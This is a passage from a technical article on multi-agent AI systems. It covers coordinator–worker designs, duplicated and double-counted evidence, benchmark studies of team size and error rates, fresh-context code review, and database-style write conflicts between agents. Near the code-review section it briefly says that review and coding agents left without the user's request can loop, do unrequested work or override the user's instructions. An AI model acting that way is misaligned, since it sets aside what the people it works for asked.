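Anthropic has since replaced both models. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 90.2% figure, because the company published neither the test nor the scores. The figure is presumably a relative gain, so a rise from 40 to 76 points would match it.

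Anthropic's multi-agent systems also used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance, so some of the team's gain may come from using more tokens. Anthropic argues that a single agent couldn't use that many tokens well because the work wouldn't fit in its context. That is plausible, but the comparison that produced the 90.2% figure didn't test it.

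### "Research the semiconductor shortage"

Early versions of the system started as many as 50 workers for a simple question, or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The coordinator also wrote instructions that were too short. In Anthropic's example, the instruction was "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. This may have left a gap for the years in between, depending on what the user wanted to know.

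Each of the three workers interpreted the phrase reasonably, but each implicitly decided which shortage to study without seeing what the others had decided. If copies of one model share a habit, they make the same choice. That helps with date formats, but it does harm here because the workers need to make different choices.

Anthropic's remedy was to have the coordinator give every worker the four items mentioned earlier. The examples in the table are invented.

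| Item | Missing context it supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the user wants to learn | Explain why carmakers ran short of chips in 2021 |
| Output format | Choices that have to match across workers | One row per factory closure, with date, owner and source |
| Tools and sources | What the coordinator knows about where to look | Use company filings before news summaries |
| Boundaries | What the other workers are covering | Only 2020 to 2022; another worker has the later years |

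A worker learns about the others only from the boundaries. These can be wrong, because the coordinator draws them before anyone has done much searching and may not yet know where the material is.

Anthropic also gave the coordinator rules for how much effort to put into each question. A simple fact gets one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four workers, and a complex question may get more than ten. The company reports that vague instructions led to duplicates and gaps, but it doesn't say how many remained after the change.

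### Two correct totals and a wrong sum

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a user asks how many outages cloud providers had last year. One worker searches the news and finds 60 incidents. Another goes through the providers' own status pages and finds 55. The coordinator adds the two numbers and reports 115. But 25 of the incidents are in both lists, so the workers found

60 + 55 − 25 = 90

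different incidents, and the report overstates the number by 28%.

The figure of 115 looks sound because both workers' counts are correct, every incident has a source, and the coordinator added correctly. A worker that rechecks its own list will find no mistake, since the 25 shared incidents belong in it. Anthropic had a language model grade its system's reports for factual accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and sensible tool use. A grader that looked up the incidents one by one could give the report with the 115 figure good marks on all five.

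The coordinator also can't find the error by analyzing the totals further. With totals of 60 and 55, the number of distinct incidents could be anywhere from 60, if the longer list contains the shorter one, to 115, if the lists don't overlap. The coordinator needs the lists themselves, with an identifier for each incident, such as the provider and starting time. A one-line program can then merge the lists and count each incident once.

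Both workers have to use the same identifier for the same event. A web address won't work, because a news article and a status page about one outage have different addresses. Even a date can fail if one worker records local time and the other universal time. The coordinator therefore has to specify the identifier in the output format before the search begins.

Workers send totals and summaries partly because long lists take up space in the coordinator's context. Anthropic suggests that workers save large results to files and send back only a reference. This is meant to save tokens and avoid losing information when one agent retells what another found, but it also keeps the full lists available for a comparison like this one.

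The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both workers missed. The second worker found 25 of the first worker's 60 incidents, or about 42%. If its 55 incidents are the same share of all incidents, there are about 132 in total. The two lists together contain 90, so neither worker found the other 42 or so. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by trapping twice and counting the animals they catch both times. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but two copies of one model with the same search engine will tend to find the same prominent incidents, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

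Boundaries could have prevented the overlap. For example, one worker could have covered January to June and the other the rest of the year. But both workers, or neither, might still report an outage that starts on 30 June and ends on 1 July.

### One source that passes for two

The coordinator can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose two workers report that a company will close a factory, and the coordinator writes that two separate searches confirmed it. If both workers read the same news article, there is only one piece of evidence. If such articles are wrong 10% of the time, two independent ones would both be wrong only 1% of the time, but reading one article twice leaves the risk at 10%. As with the outages, the coordinator can notice this if each worker returns the page's address with the claim.

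*Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a research system. Its coordinator records evidence and claims, and stores each web address only once, so that one page can't inflate the support for a claim. This doesn't help when ten websites rewrite the same press release, each with its own address. Anthropic's early agents were probably prone to that problem. Human testers noticed that they preferred content farms, which produce pages to rank high in search engines, to academic papers and personal blogs, and content farms often copy from each other. Anthropic reduced this preference by adding advice about source quality to its prompts.

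*Explore Before Committing* (2026) warns the combining agent in its prompt that several searchers may repeat one wrong answer because they followed similar evidence or assumptions. It tells the agent to prefer direct evidence from a source over weak conclusions that appear often.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a programming experiment in which four agents shared notes and results while working on libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Two of them made the same change about two minutes apart and got the same score. When they noticed, one recorded the duplication in the notes, while the other filed its result as an independent confirmation. The repeat showed that the change gives the same score twice, but it was hardly independent evidence that the change was a good idea, because both agents had started from the same code and taken the same next step.

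Within 13 minutes, the same pair had built two features twice, and the second versions didn't improve the best score. The shared notes didn't prevent this. The first overlap began before either agent had results to share. Before the second, one agent had announced its plan, but the other would have had to reread the right note to see it.

### What more searchers add

If parallel workers keep finding the same things, adding more should soon stop helping. Zhang and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp by running eight workers on each question and combining their results in different ways. They repeated the test with three worker models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

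| Model used for the workers | One worker | Vote among eight | A model combines the eight results | Argus, starting with eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own search model | 55.0 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 64.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 78.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 70.2 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 82.4 |

Voting used eight times as many searchers, but it raised the score by only about one point with one model and lowered it by three or four with the others. Having a model read and combine the results worked better, but it made little difference with the researchers' own search model.

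In Argus, the coordinator builds a graph from the workers' findings that links each piece of evidence to the claims it supports or contradicts. It labels every claim as supported, contradicted or unverified, and looks for parts of the question that no claim addresses. For each weak point, it sends out another worker with a specific query. The workers never see the graph or each other, so the coordinator directs their work only by choosing the next search.

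It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from avoiding duplicates. Argus runs follow-up searches, so it does more searching than the eight workers in a vote, and its coordinator was trained for the job. With a single worker at the start, the follow-up searches and the graph raised the score of the researchers' own model from 55.0 to 62.2. When the researchers kept all the searches but gave the coordinator the findings as plain text instead of a graph, the eight-worker version still scored 69.3, so most of its lead over the other methods doesn't depend on the graph's structure. The lead most likely comes from the extra searches, which went where evidence was missing.

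With 64 initial workers, Argus reached 86.2% but used 25.6 million tokens per question on searching, compared with 0.4 million for one worker.

*TIDE* (2026) has more direct evidence of duplication, from agents that look for problems in a workspace or a code repository. Parallel agents without shared information tended to find the same conspicuous problems, so together they found only a couple of distinct ones per case. Removing the duplicates afterwards didn't help, because it can't recover problems that no agent found. The researchers also told every agent after the first to look for less obvious problems that the others would probably miss. This increased the number of problems found in the workspace cases, though a single agent still did better, and it made the results worse in the repository cases. An agent with this instruction has to guess what the others found obvious. *TIDE* concludes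 that it is better to tell the agent what they have already found, which requires some of the work to happen in sequence.

These experiments show duplication and gaps but provide less evidence about contradictions. Although Argus labels contradicted claims, Zhang and colleagues don't report how many there were, so we still don't know how often parallel searchers contradict each other in an ordinary research report.

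### Why reading tolerates isolation better than writing

Reading is usually easier to split among workers than programming, as the comparison of PARSER with the coding agents suggested. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress, adds that research workers don't change the environment they share. Searching the web leaves it unchanged. Two workers who read the same page waste some tokens, but two workers who edit the same function can break it.

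Findings are also easier to discard than code. A coordinator can delete a doubtful claim from a report and keep the rest, whereas deleting a function breaks whatever calls it. One agent writes the whole report, which is also Cognition's rule for code, so the report doesn't mix the workers' different styles.

Some searches wouldn't gain much even if the workers could talk. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) distinguishes searches by whether one worker's result can save another worker effort. If the candidates are unrelated, ruling one out gives no information about the rest, so messages don't help, though extra workers do as long as they check different candidates. Messages help when one result rules out a whole group. If one worker establishes that a person was born in Peru, another can stop reading Bolivian registers. In a chain, where each answer is needed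 to ask the next question, extra workers don't help.

Parallel research can also take time away from writing code. Li and colleagues describe a Kimi Code run in which 17 workers investigated tailspin, a program that highlights log files, so that the coordinator could rebuild it. No worker was assigned to write code. The coordinator waited for all the reports and was still planning when the run ended. The result passed none of the 785 tests.

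As with the market reports on Asia and Europe, isolation becomes risky when the coordinator has to compare or add up what the workers return. In another invented example, two workers each look up a different company's revenue. The first finds €950 million for the year to March 2026, and the second finds $1,000 million for the calendar year 2025. If the output format only asks for "revenue in millions", the coordinator receives 950 and 1,000 and ranks the second company higher. At $1.10 to the euro, the first company's revenue is $1,045 million, so the ranking is wrong, and even after conversion the figures cover different periods. Both numbers match their sources, and they don't contradict each other because they describe different companies, so even a coordinator that looks for contradictions has no reason to investigate.

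Mismatched definitions are harder to fix afterward than mismatched units. In the outage example, one worker may count every interruption while the other counts only those that lasted more than an hour. Identifiers still show which incidents are in both lists, but if an incident is missing from the second list, the coordinator can't tell whether the worker didn't find it or left it out on purpose. The coordinator therefore has to state the definition and the period before the workers start. For units, it can ask the workers to return each figure as the source gives it, with its currency, and convert the figures itself.

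### Can agents learn to coordinate?

Anthropic improved its system by rewriting prompts, but Epoch AI expects prompts that fix the number of workers and their roles in advance to be temporary. Users once had to tell models to "think step by step", until developers trained models to do so unprompted. With enough computing power, models could likewise learn by trial and error when to split a job, how many workers to start and how to resolve conflicts. The agents doing the job also know more about it than the person who wrote the prompt beforehand. Epoch AI says it is an open problem how many tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context, but believes most economically relevant ones can be.

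Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, presented a system of this kind in early 2026. Kimi's announcement of the model K2.5 describes Agent Swarm, in which the coordinator decides for itself how to divide a job among up to 100 workers. Only the coordinator learns. The workers use a fixed copy of the model, and the coordinator receives a reward after each attempt:

reward = λ₁ × (starting workers) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

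Without the first term, which rewards starting workers, the coordinator tended to use a single agent for everything, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But this reward can also lead the coordinator to start many workers for no purpose, so the second term rewards only finished subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which measure how long a job takes when workers run at the same time. The count for each stage is the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest worker. If the coordinator takes one step to start three workers, and they need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31, although the agents took 53 steps in total. Splitting the longest subtask into two halves of 15 steps would reduce the count to 16.

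This measure rewards an even division of the work, but it doesn't penalise duplicates. A fourth worker that repeats the 10-step search leaves the count at 31, and its finished subtask counts towards the reward while λ₂ is above zero. Overlap and contradictions lower the reward only if they make the final result worse and the grader notices. The formula doesn't directly reward good boundaries between subtasks, though a coordinator trained this way could still learn to draw them if they produce better answers.

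According to Prompting Guide, a website that summarises Moonshot's technical report, Agent Swarm raised K2.5's score on BrowseComp from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, a test in which agents fill large tables with facts from the web, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. Moonshot also claims that the swarm finishes such wide searches up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. These are all the company's own measurements, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the full algorithm isn't public, which limits attempts to reproduce them. The later model K2.6 can run 300 workers, but Moonshot's figures for it describe the system's size and add no evidence about the training.

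When Agent Swarm launched, its workers could not message each other; Kimi's introduction to the product lists direct communication as a future addition. The same page presents this isolation as a way to prevent groupthink, because independent agents can reach different conclusions that the coordinator must then reconcile. But copies of one model reading the same pages are not independent, so isolating them does not give this protection.

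K2.5 looks weaker in an outside test. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as coordinators on 400 tasks. K2.5 kept the most workers running at once, but it scored 12.05 on the tasks based on WideSearch, while GPT-5.4 scored 38.67. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time through parallel work, with far fewer workers running. The scores can't be compared with Moonshot's own, because *SwarmBench* used its own framework instead of Agent Swarm. Its coordinator couldn't search for itself, couldn't see part of the task, and had to pick its workers from a set of cheaper models such as GPT-5 mini. K2.5 did much better on tasks that depend on assigning roles to workers, where it came close to GPT-5.4. What it learned in Moonshot's system may not carry over to every other system.

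The better answers didn't come from running the workers in parallel. In the same test, another system with GPT-5.4 as coordinator ran its workers one after another and scored 38.55 on wide search, practically the same as the parallel version.

The coordinators were weakest at combining the workers' results, according to a language model that graded each stage. They were better at dividing a job and handing out the parts. Gao and colleagues then tried to improve the coordinators without training, by adding lessons from earlier runs to their context. The lessons covered ways to organise a job, practical tricks, and the strengths and weaknesses of each worker model. GPT-5.4's score rose from 38.67 to 41.59 on wide search and from 48.19 to 54.65 on writing long surveys of research papers. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4's lessons to four other models, results improved in 14 of 16 comparisons.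 Each task type had only 50 examples, so the smaller gains may be chance. Still, even a model as capable as GPT-5.4 apparently benefited from written advice about coordination, and the descriptions of what each worker could do helped most.

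## What a checking coordinator catches: 260 configurations compared

A coordinator that checks its workers' results before combining them might have prevented some of the failures described so far. Researchers at Google and MIT measured how much such a check helps, in a study they released in December 2025 and later extended. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* presents the study as a challenge to the assumption that "more agents are better".

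Its most quoted result is that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent workers and 4.4 with a coordinator. The study's success rates rule out the common reading that independent workers fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

### Five arrangements of agents

The researchers tested 260 configurations, each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. They compared five arrangements:

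- A single agent did the whole task in at most 10 steps.
- Three independent agents worked without any contact, and the system then combined their outputs.
- A coordinator directed three workers for up to five rounds and checked what they returned.
- Three agents debated as equals for three rounds and settled on an answer.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator, but its workers could also exchange some messages directly.

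The researchers describe the independent arrangement as suited to ensemble-style reasoning, which usually means several separate attempts at one problem. That differs from the coding jobs above, in which each worker wrote a different part of a program.

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to larger ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All arrangements had the same tools. The researchers say every arrangement also had the same compute, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their efficiency figures don't fit this. Teams with a coordinator succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which is possible only if the teams used about three times as many tokens.

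### Large gains on one task, large losses on another

The table shows how often single agents succeeded on the first four benchmarks, and how much three of the team arrangements changed that rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Coordinator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
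| WorkBench: email, calendars and other office jobs | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| PlanCraft: crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −41% |

The percentage changes are relative to the single agent's score. The largest gain was 80.8% on Finance Agent, where the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The largest loss was 70.0% on PlanCraft, where the score fell from 56.8% to 17.0%.

The researchers attribute the contrast to how well each task can be split. For a question about a company, one agent can study revenue, another costs and a third the competition. In PlanCraft, every crafting step changes the inventory that later steps depend on. If one agent uses the last planks to make sticks, another can no longer build a table from them. A coordinator still raised the teams' success rate from 17% to 28%, but a single agent succeeded twice as often as the coordinated teams.

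Averaged over these four benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, debating teams 47.7%, teams with a coordinator 46.3%, hybrid teams 45.2% and independent teams 37.0%. The coordinator made up for the harm of isolation, but on average it didn't make a team better than a single agent. In ParallACT, a coordinator that had read both developers' requests also brought Opus 4.8 close to a single agent's results but not above them.

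Adding agents also increases communication. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a team with a coordinator 28, and a hybrid team 44. The researchers' fitted curve predicts 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. With a fixed budget, each agent in a large team has little left for its own reasoning. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from coordinated teams larger than five.

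### The 45% threshold

The study's most robust finding is that more agents tended not to help on tasks where a single agent already scored above roughly 45%. The threshold comes from an equation that the researchers fitted to the first 180 configurations. According to this equation, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.063 − 0.408 × P

where P measures how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.063 / 0.408 ≈ 0.154. The researchers convert this to a score of about 45%. Since the average score was itself 46.6%, a point slightly above average should be somewhat higher than 45%, so the exact number shouldn't carry much weight.

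The researchers later added two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). The threshold predicted the result correctly for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). On the software repairs, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% alone to 35% with a coordinator, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%. But each score rests on only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because a model that scores unusually well by luck when it works alone will probably do worse in any second test, with or without a team.

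A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will help, either. Single agents solved only 32% of the web research tasks, well below the threshold, and adding a coordinator didn't improve that result.

The full equation also includes the model's general ability, the number of tools and several measures of coordination. It explains a modest part of the differences between configurations, with an R² of 0.373 on those left out of the fit, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The first version, with four benchmarks, reached 0.513. The researchers report that the equation still correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of left-out configurations. When they applied it to three newer models on web research, however, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three, but coordinated or debating teams did better each time.

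### What the coordinator corrected

The researchers sorted the agents' errors into four kinds. A contradiction means an agent both asserts and denies something, or draws a conclusion that violates its own premises. Numerical drift means rounding or conversion mistakes accumulate until a result is more than 5% off. Omitted context means an agent fails to use something established earlier. In a coordination failure, agents misread a message, clash over who does what, or work from different versions of the shared state.

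| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Coordinator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Coordination failure | none | none | 1.8% | 3.2% |

Independent agents made the first three kinds of error about as often as a single agent. The coordinator reduced omitted context the most, to a third of its rate among independent agents. A coordinator is best placed to catch these omissions because it receives every worker's output.

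Coordination introduces its own errors. These were rare in teams that used either a coordinator or debate, but reached 12.4% in hybrid teams, where workers took instructions from a coordinator and messages from each other. Numerical drift was also worse in hybrid teams (26.4%), because rounding errors spread from agent to agent.

The coordinator didn't have to be the strongest model. On web research, the researchers paired a strong and a weak model from each of the three companies and tested each model as the coordinator, with the other as the workers. For all three companies, a weak coordinator with strong workers scored higher than the reverse, by 2 to 5 percentage points. Differences that small could be chance, despite their consistency. If they are real, using the stronger model for the work helps more than using it for the checking.

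The researchers built their categories on MAST, a 2025 classification of failures in multi-agent systems. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, review 27 papers on the failures of agents and describe MAST's 14 types of failure, which fall into three groups. Examples from the earlier cases show what the groups cover:

- Specification issues concern the task and the roles. The instruction "research the semiconductor shortage" left three workers to guess which shortage it meant.
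- Misalignment between agents arises while they work. One worker returned file permissions as a number while another tested for text.
- Verification failures concern the check at the end. One coordinator tested a program's normal output, skipped its error messages and declared the job complete.

One failure can belong to several groups. The permissions clash was a misalignment, but the coordinator could also have specified the format, and a joint check found the mistake. Each group's share of failures in a study therefore depends partly on whether the study classifies failures by their origin or by the last chance to stop them.

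Albayaydh and colleagues add that researchers knew about these coordination problems decades before language models existed. Older multi-agent systems also had to communicate and negotiate with limited information. But today's agents receive their roles in ordinary language and often work without a formally checked protocol, so two agents can interpret the same sentence differently without either getting an error message.

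### Where the 17.2 comes from

An early version of the study defines error amplification as a team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. By that definition, 17.2 is impossible. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, and no team can fail on more than 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.534, or about 1.87. Independent teams in fact failed on 63.0% of tasks, which gives

0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18

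A more general argument reaches a similar conclusion without the study's data. Suppose each of n workers makes an error with probability p, and one error is enough to spoil the result. The chance that at least one worker errs is at most

p + p + … + p = np

This limit holds even if the workers' errors are related, because related errors overlap and make the true chance smaller. With three workers and p = 5%, the limit is 15%. If the errors are independent, the exact chance is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%. The limit is n times the single agent's failure rate p, so three workers can fail at most three times as often as one. A ratio of 17.2 would require at least 18 workers, but the study's independent teams had three.

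The argument rests on the assumption that each worker errs as often as the single agent would. Workers that lack context may err more often, in which case the ratio could exceed n. The limit of 1.87 does not depend on this assumption.

The revised version of the study keeps the number but calls it trace-level amplification. The researchers calculated it from tokens in the agents' execution traces, the written records of their runs, and they define a separate measure for failed tasks. A measure taken from the traces can grow much faster than the number of failed tasks. If three workers each copy one wrong revenue figure into six later steps, the traces contain 18 wrong statements, but the team gives only one wrong answer.

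The study also compares factual error rates. If E₁ is the rate for a single agent and E₂ the rate for a team, the share of errors that the team removes is

(E₁ − E₂) / E₁

Independent teams made about 4.6% more errors than a single agent. Teams in which agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer errors on average, and 31.4% fewer on the financial questions, where numbers in a fixed format are easy to verify. If a single agent had an error rate of 20%, independent agents would have a rate of about 21%, and agents that checked each other about 15.5%.

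The next table puts the three measures side by side, with a single agent as 1.

| Measure | Independent workers | With a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Factual errors | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Failed tasks | 1.18 | 1.01 |

The 0.77 is the average for all three arrangements in which agents checked each other (coordinator, debate and hybrid). Compared with a single agent, a coordinator more than quadruples errors on the trace-level measure, while teams with checks make about a quarter fewer errors on the factual measure. The trace-level figure clearly doesn't measure how often the final result is wrong. In all three rows, the coordinator does better than independent workers.

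The 17.2 also can't be used to show that isolation is more dangerous in one kind of work than in another, because the researchers applied each arrangement's single trace-level value to every benchmark. The first version of the paper claimed that amplified errors did more harm on tasks with many tools, but with all six benchmarks that effect changed sign and was no longer significant (p = 0.332).

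Results with newer models were also mixed. On web research, independent agents did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%), but slightly better with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% against 36%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36% against 34%).

### What a summary leaves out

A coordinator can check only what reaches it, which is usually a worker's final message. Information theory limits how useful that message can be. Let A be the correct answer to the user's question, F everything a worker found, and S the worker's summary. If the worker writes the summary from its findings alone, the data-processing inequality applies:

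I(A; S) ≤ I(A; F)

Here I(A; S) is the mutual information between the answer and the summary. It measures, in bits, how much the summary reduces uncertainty about the answer. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the findings it came from.

Suppose a program has crashed and there are four equally likely causes, two in the database and two in the network. Finding the cause takes two bits of information. A worker reads the logs and identifies the cause, an expired database password. If it reports only "the problem is in the database", the coordinator receives one bit and still has two causes to choose from. It can't work out which one is right by reasoning about that sentence. It has to ask the worker, read the logs or get the missing bit from somewhere else.

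The proof is short. Once someone knows the findings, the summary adds nothing, so the findings and the summary together contain I(A; F) bits about the answer. The same total also equals what the summary contains plus whatever the findings add to it:

I(A; F) = I(A; S) + I(A; F | S)

The last term can't be negative, so I(A; S) can't be larger than I(A; F). The loss is zero if the summary keeps everything relevant to the answer. In Silo-Bench's search for the largest number, for example, an agent loses nothing relevant by sending only its own largest number. But the worker has to know what is relevant. In the crash example, "the problem is in the database" would have been a complete answer if the coordinator only wanted to know which team to call.

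If the coordinator shortens the message again for the user, the inequality applies again, and the second summary can't restore what the first one lost. The limit applies to each worker's contribution, so several workers' summaries together can still give the coordinator more information than any one worker had.

The inequality describes the information available, which may be more than a model can use. A perfect reader would always do at least as well with the full findings as with a summary, but a real model may miss an important line in 100,000 tokens of logs and use it when it appears in a 200-word summary.

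### One agent or a team, with equal compute

A 2026 Stanford study tested whether teams of agents outperform a single agent given the same amount of compute. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-30B, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team on two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning. The teams included debates, ensembles, and chains in which each agent continues the previous one's work.

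With equal compute, the single agent was nearly always the best or tied for best, and it used considerably fewer resources than the teams. The researchers attribute this to information being lost at every handoff between agents, whereas a single agent keeps all its reasoning in one place.

Structured teams outperformed the single agent when the researchers corrupted much of the input text, because splitting up the work helped them filter out the noise. Teams also gained more with weaker models. The error analysis showed that single agents sometimes reasoned too narrowly, while teams considered more possibilities and occasionally found an answer the single agent missed. Debate was the best of the team designs.

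These exceptions fit the distinction between having information and using it. The single agent's advantage depends on using a long context well, and noise or a weak model makes that harder. PARSER showed the same effect with long documents, where a team of small models did much better than the same small model reading everything at once.

The Stanford result and the 81% gain on financial questions come from different tasks, which may explain why they seem to conflict. According to The Decoder, the Stanford study covers only reasoning about text, not tool use. Financial analysis requires looking things up, which several agents can do at the same time. Judging by the token figures, the financial teams may also have had more compute than the single agent. Separating these explanations would require repeating the financial test with a single agent that actually gets as many tokens as the team.

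### A reviewer that knows less

Missing context has mostly done harm so far, but code review may be an exception. In his April 2026 post, Yan reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs per pull request written by its coding agent, Devin, and that about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. The review agent worked best when it started without any of the coding agent's context.

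These are the vendor's figures for its own product. Yan gives no numbers for a reviewer that shares the author's context, so the claim that a fresh context works better rests on the company's experience. Yan also doesn't say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms or how many real bugs the reviewer missed.

His explanation is still plausible. After hours of work, the author's context is full of abandoned ideas, command output and old errors, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. The reviewer reads only the changes and looks up whatever else it needs. It also has to work out from the code what the program does, so it can question the author's assumptions. If a user asked for an insecure login, the author may simply have built it, but a reviewer that never saw the request will probably object.

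The benefit depends on the two agents making different mistakes. Suppose an author leaves a serious fault in 20% of its changes, and a reviewer misses 30% of such faults. If the misses have nothing to do with why the author made the mistake, a fault remains in

0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

of changes. If the reviewer shares the misunderstanding that caused the faults, it may miss nearly all of them, and the figure stays close to 20%. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, makes a similar point about systems in which an action needs a second, independent approval: his limits on the remaining errors take into account how far the two sets of errors are correlated. A fresh context removes misunderstandings that come from the author's conversation, but it can't remove habits that both agents learned in training. Yan is less worried about those, because he assumes that training is now of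 high quality.

This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality. The reviewer gets the code itself, so it doesn't have to rely on a summary to find faults visible in the code. But it loses information about what the user wanted, so it can't tell whether a strange rule is a mistake or a requirement, and it won't notice a missing feature that nothing in the code mentions. Cognition therefore sends the findings back to the agent that wrote the code, which uses the original request to decide which ones to fix. Without that step, the two agents can get stuck in a loop, do work nobody asked for or override the user's instructions.

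Cognition found the opposite for advisers, the stronger models that a cheaper main model consults about difficult decisions. An adviser works best when it receives a copy of the whole context and a broad question such as "what should I do?" If the main model selects only the parts it considers relevant, it may leave out what matters, especially if it doesn't understand the problem. Even a full copy lacks any file that the main model never opened. Advisers then tend to guess what the file contains, when they should tell the main model to read it and ask again. An adviser needs information about what the user wants and what the main model has already tried, but a reviewer can find many faults in finished code without it.

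A fresh reviewer also doesn't solve the problem of parallel work if it reads only one worker's changes. It would have to read the merged code to find the outdated price in the earlier cache example.

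## Agents that change the same records at the same time

When agents change a budget, a calendar or a running server, there is often no chance to review the change before it is used, as there is with merged code. Each change takes effect immediately, and other agents may already be acting on it. Database designers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that look like poor communication between agents are the faults those designers learned to prevent.

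### Three faults known from databases

A stale read occurs when an agent relies on information that has changed since the agent read it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent reads a configuration file and writes a program that connects to the addresses in it. While the first agent is working, another agent changes the addresses, so the finished program uses the old ones. The bulk update that bypassed the price cache also came from stale information.

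In a lost update, one agent's change erases another's. Suppose two agents open the same version of a shared file. The first speeds up one function and saves the file. The second fixes a bug in another function and saves its own version, which still contains the slow function. The file looks fine, but the first agent's work has disappeared. If the agents had worked in separate copies, Git would have combined the two changes because they affect different lines.

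Write skew is harder to notice because neither agent overwrites the other's changes. Suppose agent A books the venue and agent B books the catering for an event with a total budget of 100.

| Step | What happens | Venue | Catering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads both lines and finds nothing spent | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B reads both lines and finds nothing spent | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A books a venue for 60 | 60 | 0 |
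| 4 | B books catering for 60 | 60 | 60 |

Each booking fits the budget its agent saw, and both succeed, but together they cost 120. A system that checks only for overlapping writes finds no conflict, because A changed the venue line and B changed the catering line. To find the fault, it would have to compare what each agent wrote with what the other had read.

A serialisable system allows only results that the agents could have reached by working one at a time. Whichever agent goes first, the other reads that 60 is spent and 40 is left, so neither order leads to a total of 120.

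The system can detect this without access to the budget rule. A read the catering line before B changed it, so A must come before B in any equivalent order. But B also read the venue line before A changed it, so B must come before A. Both can't be true, so no equivalent order exists.

A designer who foresees the problem can also store the remaining budget in a single record that every booking has to update. Both bookings then write to the same record, so a simpler check is enough to catch the conflict. This works for a budget, but agents often depend on rules that nobody has written down.

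### A repair and a copy that cross

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a similar fault on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers whose software keeps programs running. An update had put a faulty version of a program on several services. Agent A had to find and repair all the affected services. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of one service, `geo`, which meant creating an extra copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic. B's instructions were to give the copy the same version as `geo`.

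A listed the services before the canary existed. B then read the version of `geo`, which was still faulty, and created the canary from it. A repaired the three faulty services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty version. No alarm went off, because the canary wasn't receiving traffic yet. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had finished before A started, A would have found the canary along with the other faulty services.

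Lyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model would have acted no differently, since each step was correct when the agent took it, but that may go too far. A's closing check listed the new canary, but A decided that the canary was outside the problem it had to fix. An agent that read its task more broadly might have looked at the version.

### Teams that choose their own tasks

Agents interfere with each other more often when nobody assigns the work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on writing 20 small Python functions, each in its own file in a shared folder. Depending on the version of the task, 2, 10 or 16 of the functions formed a chain in which each one needed the one before. All agents in a team used the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

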